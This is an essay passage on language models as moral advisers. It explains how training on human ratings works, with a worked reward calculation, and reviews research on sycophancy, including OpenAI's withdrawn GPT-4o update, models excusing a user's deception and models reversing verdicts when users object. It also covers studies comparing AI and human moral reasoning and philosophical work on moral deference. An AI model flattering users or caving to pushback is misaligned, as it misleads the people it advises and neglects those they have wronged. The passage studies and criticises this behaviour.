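Court practice supports Olah here. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has to step down, and Firth's ideal observer has no favourites either. But the conflict is mostly verbal, because a judge can have something at stake in two senses. She may stand to gain if one side wins, which is a reason to distrust her. Or it may matter to her that she decides correctly, because she cares about the people in front of her or would be ashamed of a careless mistake. Cantwell Smith required only this second kind of stake, so he could call judgement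 dispassionate. Adam Smith's impartial spectator (1759) similarly has no personal interest in the quarrel but sympathises with both parties.

A system without even that concern need not reach worse verdicts. A pocket calculator does arithmetic very well without any interest in it, and a moral verdict could also be correct even if nothing mattered to the system that produced it. Concern is useful because someone who cares about a patient is more likely to notice that his case is unusual and to keep looking. Mitchell thinks that AI systems still can't deal reliably with situations outside what they have learned. If she is right, we have good reason not to leave such cases to them. But her claim is about performance, and it could be false of a later system that cared no more than present ones do.

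In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost much of his normal emotional response after damage to his frontal lobes. He did well on tests about how people should handle hypothetical social and moral problems. In his own life he made one disastrous decision after another, and lost his job, his savings and his marriage. This is a single case, and EVR had grown up with ordinary emotions, so he may have been drawing on what he learned then. Still, his case suggests that someone can give sound answers to hypothetical problems without much feeling at the time, and that acting well may require more.

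The argument from stakes supports the claim about role more strongly. If the hospital team wrongly stops treating the old man, the doctor who made the decision can lose her job, and she may lie awake over it. She can also apologise to his son. A program that loses nothing can't answer for a decision in that way, even if it makes fewer mistakes than she does. The hospital could pay compensation for an error by its software, as it would for a faulty ventilator, but the son may also want an apology from someone who is sorry.

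## Language models as moral advisers trained on approval

People who may owe someone an apology sometimes ask a chatbot about what they did. Suppose Ruth tells her colleague Owen in confidence that she is looking for another job. Owen tells their manager, and a month later he gets the promotion Ruth was expecting. He then asks a chatbot whether what he did was fine, hoping it will say yes.

Many people ask chatbots for this kind of advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that about 6 per cent of conversations with Claude models in March and April 2026 asked for personal guidance, and that 12 per cent of those were about relationships. The answer Owen gets will depend partly on the model's training, which usually includes rewarding answers that people like.

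### How ratings become a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. After that comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in its standard form has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
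2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a number, *r*, and the usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney studies, with *e*^*r* as an answer's strength.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

The last step maximises the average, over many prompts and the answers the model gives to them, of

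*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log( *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*) ).

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it would have done so before this stage. The number *β* sets how heavily the model is penalised for moving away from its earlier probabilities. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people compared. Without it, the language model may learn to give strange answers that score highly but that nobody would like.

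If training worked perfectly, each answer's new probability would be its old one multiplied by *e*^(*r*/*β*), then rescaled to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the starting model tells Owen he wronged Ruth, and a 20 per cent chance that it tells him he did nothing wrong. If three out of four raters, imagining themselves in his place, prefer the reassuring answer, its reward is higher than the other answer's by log 3, or about 1.1. With *β* at 1, the chance that the chatbot reassures him rises from 20 to 43 per cent. With *β* at 0.5 it rises to 69 per cent, and with *β* at 0.25 to 95 per cent.

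This calculation does not include Ruth. Whether Owen wronged her depends on what she trusted him with and what he did with it, and these facts affect the reward only if the raters care about them. The penalty doesn't protect her either, because it keeps the model close to its starting point whether that was good or bad.

Whether human feedback teaches flattery depends largely on who rates the answers and what they are asked. If the raters had no stake in the story and were told to choose the better advice, most of them might prefer the answer that Owen doesn't want, and training would then make the model more honest with him.

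Models sometimes excuse deception. Stanford University (2026) quotes a reply to someone who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. According to the reply, this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The reply never calls the deception right, which may be why users don't notice the flattery.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

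In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. "Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them.

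One of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. This was an early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no figures to support this. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release over such impressions even when the user tests look good. At the time, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required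 before release measured it.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Giving weight to long-term satisfaction would probably help. If Ruth finds out and stops speaking to Owen, he may wish the chatbot had been franker. But if she never finds out, he may stay satisfied with its answer for the rest of his life, which would not make the answer more accurate.

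### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time. In a case described by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", whereas the top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

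The human figure is zero, but only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. Any single reader would probably have excused some of the posters. The researchers say their findings also held when they used online workers' judgements as the baseline. In a response to Shaoshuai Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), they accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. A close friend might take Owen's side more often than a stranger would, or less often.

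Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they had behaved in a way the forum had condemned, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, which the researchers had set up either to support their side or to express disapproval. Two of the three experiments had already appeared in a 2025 preprint of the same title.

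| Effect of a flattering reply, compared with a critical one | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply was labelled human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Of the participants who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. Yet participants in all three experiments rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher. They often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

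These experiments compare flattery with criticism, so they can't show how much flattery reduced people's willingness to apologise and how much criticism increased it. The researchers left out a neutral condition because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The study didn't measure willingness to apologise, but it suggests that flattery may do less damage than the comparison with criticism implies.

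Being less willing to make amends isn't always a mistake. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been about to apologise for something that wasn't their fault. A chatbot that always told people to apologise would lead more of them to make amends, but it would be a bad adviser to anyone with a bullying partner. The experiments show that flattering advice affects what people intend to do, and that people rate it highly even when most outsiders think it wrong, so their ratings are poor evidence of whether the advice was right.

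Warning people doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust, but had no clear effect on how far they thought they should apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The results don't rule out a small benefit.

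People also choose flattery, though not overwhelmingly. In another study by Hafner's group, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that flattered them, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, mainly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred to be challenged were more likely to say they had chosen the most objective advice. A developer who trained a single model on the majority's choice would give the other users something they didn't want.

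The same group also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly talked to a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others.

### Ratings of moral advice

The best evidence that language models could replace human advisers comes from studies in which people compare moral reasoning by models and humans. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues published one in 2024, based on Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a computer from a person. They showed 299 American adults explanations of why various acts were or weren't wrong, some written by university students and some by GPT-4. Participants didn't know that a computer had written any of them, and rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including how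 virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed. When they were then asked to guess which explanations were the computer's, they did much better than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed Turing's test, but Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised its explanations by their higher quality.

In a more demanding comparison in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-4o answer readers' moral questions from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. The Americans they surveyed rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

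This is a strong result, and flattery doesn't easily explain it, because the raters were judging advice given to other people and had no personal reason to prefer a soothing answer. Most people with a moral problem also can't consult Appiah, and Owen might otherwise ask a friend who has never liked Ruth.

But like Delphi's score, these ratings measure what people thought of the advice, which can be fluent and balanced but still wrong. Appiah also writes for newspaper readers, who want to be interested as well as guided, so people may find a plainer answer more useful than his. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably get higher ratings.

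### Spotting what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise studies that treat predicting people's moral verdicts as a test of moral reasoning. They use an analogy with arithmetic. Many people believe that dividing a number always makes it smaller. If most people said that 8 divided by a half was 4, a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also output 4, making it an excellent model of people but bad at arithmetic. Kilov and colleagues place Delphi in this category.

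The analogy shows that predicting answers and working them out are different abilities. It is less helpful for telling which one a system has, because anyone can check that 8 divided by a half is 16, but Owen's question has no equally simple check. Kilov and colleagues therefore tested several parts of moral reasoning separately. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, explain how much each mattered and why, reach a conclusion, and identify any further information that might affect it.

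Their first experiment tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 on 12 cases from published research. For comparison, the researchers collected several answers to each case from members of the public and kept the best one. They then asked 590 assessors which of two answers did better on each part of the task. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any part, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. The differences were modest. On identifying relevant features, for example, assessors would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one an estimated 58 per cent of the time.

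Published cases may have appeared in the models' training data, and their writers had already removed most of the irrelevant detail. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore used 12 new cases that included irrelevant detail and avoided morally loaded words. Written this way, Owen's story might mention the weather, the canteen and a delayed train, and say that Ruth "mentioned" her plans, without using the word "confidence". This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude did worst, with assessors preferring its answer about 41 per cent of the time. Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how much each feature mattered. None of the models differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion.

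This combination is worrying in an adviser. A model that overlooks the confidence can still give Owen a well-organised answer about ambition and office politics, and he may find it convincing because he would rather overlook the confidence too.

However, the experiment still partly has the problem it was meant to solve. The 586 assessors were members of the public, so "better" still means "preferred by the people asked". Kilov and colleagues also obtained answers from professional moral philosophers, which did no better than the public's. Philosophers may have no special skill at everyday cases, or the assessors may not have recognised it. The second experiment also used new answers from the public, so part of the reversal could be because those answers were better. GPT-4o had also rewritten the cases, which may have made them easier for it to answer.

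The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and models from 2026 may do much better. Anthropic provides some evidence of this, reporting that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview were better than earlier versions at looking past a user's framing of a problem. For example, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is a company's account of selected examples, and nobody had added irrelevant detail to the conversation to test the model.

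### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Training on human feedback is part of a wider approach that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls "preferentist". This approach assumes that people's preferences adequately represent their values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of everyone.

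Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, often at the moment when someone asks. Owen cares about loyalty, his career and being thought well of, and he may never have ranked them. He prefers the kind answer when he is tired and ashamed, but he may prefer the honest one if he imagines reading the conversation to his daughter. Neither choice reveals a fixed ranking he already had, so a system meant to satisfy "his preferences" doesn't yet have a definite aim.

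They also point out that little can be inferred from choices alone. They cite a result that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues what she wants and a person who consistently pursues the opposite. We reject the second description because of what we already believe about people, not because of the choices. Even if researchers could identify someone's preferences exactly, expected utility theory would not settle which preferences were acceptable. It requires only that preferences be consistent, and those of a man who consistently betrays his friends for money meet that requirement.

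A defender of preference data can reply that much of it is better than this suggests. A rater asked which of two answers is more honest is applying a standard, and may choose an answer she doesn't enjoy reading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would agree that such judgements are useful, but they object to developers then combining them with other choices as if they all expressed what people want overall.

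They propose that developers align each system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone affected. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which might include refusing to tell a user that he was right after hearing only his side. Negotiation would give people in Ruth's position a say, which they don't have when only users rate the answers. But it would be hard to organise, and people who disagree about loyalty will also disagree about what a good assistant should say about it. Any agreement would still be only what people had accepted, and it could be unjust if some of those affected had little power to refuse it.

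Developers have tried a simpler version in which they write the standards themselves. Anthropic described one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and a model then compares pairs of answers by those principles, replacing much of the human rating. The rest of the training is much the same. The reward now depends on how well an answer fits the principles, as the grading model interprets them, rather than on whether a user liked it.

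Anthropic used a method of this kind to reduce sycophancy. Its automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all conversations in which users asked for guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back, compared with 9 per cent when they did not. The company therefore wrote artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first answer or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written constitution.

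To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user and had the new models continue them. In relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges that its graders make mistakes and that it can't say how much the new training contributed, because other things also changed between the two models.

Regardless of these figures, written principles have the advantage that people can dispute them. Ruth can read a rule about one-sided accounts and argue that it is too weak, which she can't do with a million thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI's experience shows that a written principle achieves little if nobody tests whether the model follows it.

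### Taking someone else's word for it

Even if a chatbot gave excellent moral advice, it might be a mistake for Owen to accept its verdict without understanding the reasons, which philosophers call moral deference. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, discuss a 2018 proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for software that would work out what follows from each user's own principles. Like Firth's ideal observer, it would be consistent and free of emotion, and its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Liu and colleagues object that people's values shift with context, so a user could never enter his "true" ones. They also warn that people who only have to accept or reject advice may lose the skill of making moral judgements, but they cite no experiment with such an adviser.

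In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills gave a fuller account of what is missing. She distinguished knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. If a reliable friend tells Owen that he wronged Ruth, he may come to know it. But if he doesn't see why, he won't know what to do if another colleague confides that she is stealing from the company, where keeping the secret may be wrong. Hills thought that understanding also matters for acting well and for justifying ourselves to others. Without it, Owen could apologise to Ruth but couldn't explain why what he did was wrong.

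Sarah McGrath asked why moral deference seems odd. People rely on others for most of what they know about medicine, history and the weather. If there are moral facts, and some people are better at discovering them, relying on those people should be just as sensible. In work published in 2009 and 2011, she explored several explanations, including the difficulty of recognising a moral expert. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have to check a moral adviser's verdicts against our own moral views, which may be the views that need correcting.

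This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on a chatbot's moral verdicts. High ratings can't serve as the independent check, but we can still look for what everyone agrees are faults, such as inconsistency. A model that reverses its verdict merely because a user complains is a poor adviser by that test.

Paulina Sliwa defended reliance on moral advice in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012). She pointed out that people ask friends for moral advice all the time and that this often seems admirable. People may have good reason to distrust their own judgement, perhaps because they are angry or have something to gain. If they want to do the right thing and a wiser friend tells them what it is, they can act well by following the advice. Philosophers' examples of relying on moral advice may seem odd because the person in them doesn't know something obvious, and there may be nothing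 wrong with asking.

Sliwa's position seems right for many ordinary cases and is compatible with most of what Hills says about the value of understanding. A mother who can't see why a remark hurt her son so much can apologise on her sister's advice and come to understand later. Withholding the apology until she had worked out the reasons herself would be worse.

Outside advice is useful to Owen because getting the promotion has biased him, but a model trained to please him has acquired a version of the same bias. Unlike Delphi, which gives only verdicts, a chatbot can explain itself. If it tells Owen that Ruth trusted him with something that could lose her the promotion and that he used it to get ahead, he can see for himself that this is true. He is then no longer deferring to the chatbot, and it matters less whether the machine has anything at stake. But the same training can also produce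 a plausible case for the opposite verdict, that he had a duty to be open with his manager. He would do better to ask the chatbot for the strongest case Ruth could make against him, and then see whether he has an honest reply.
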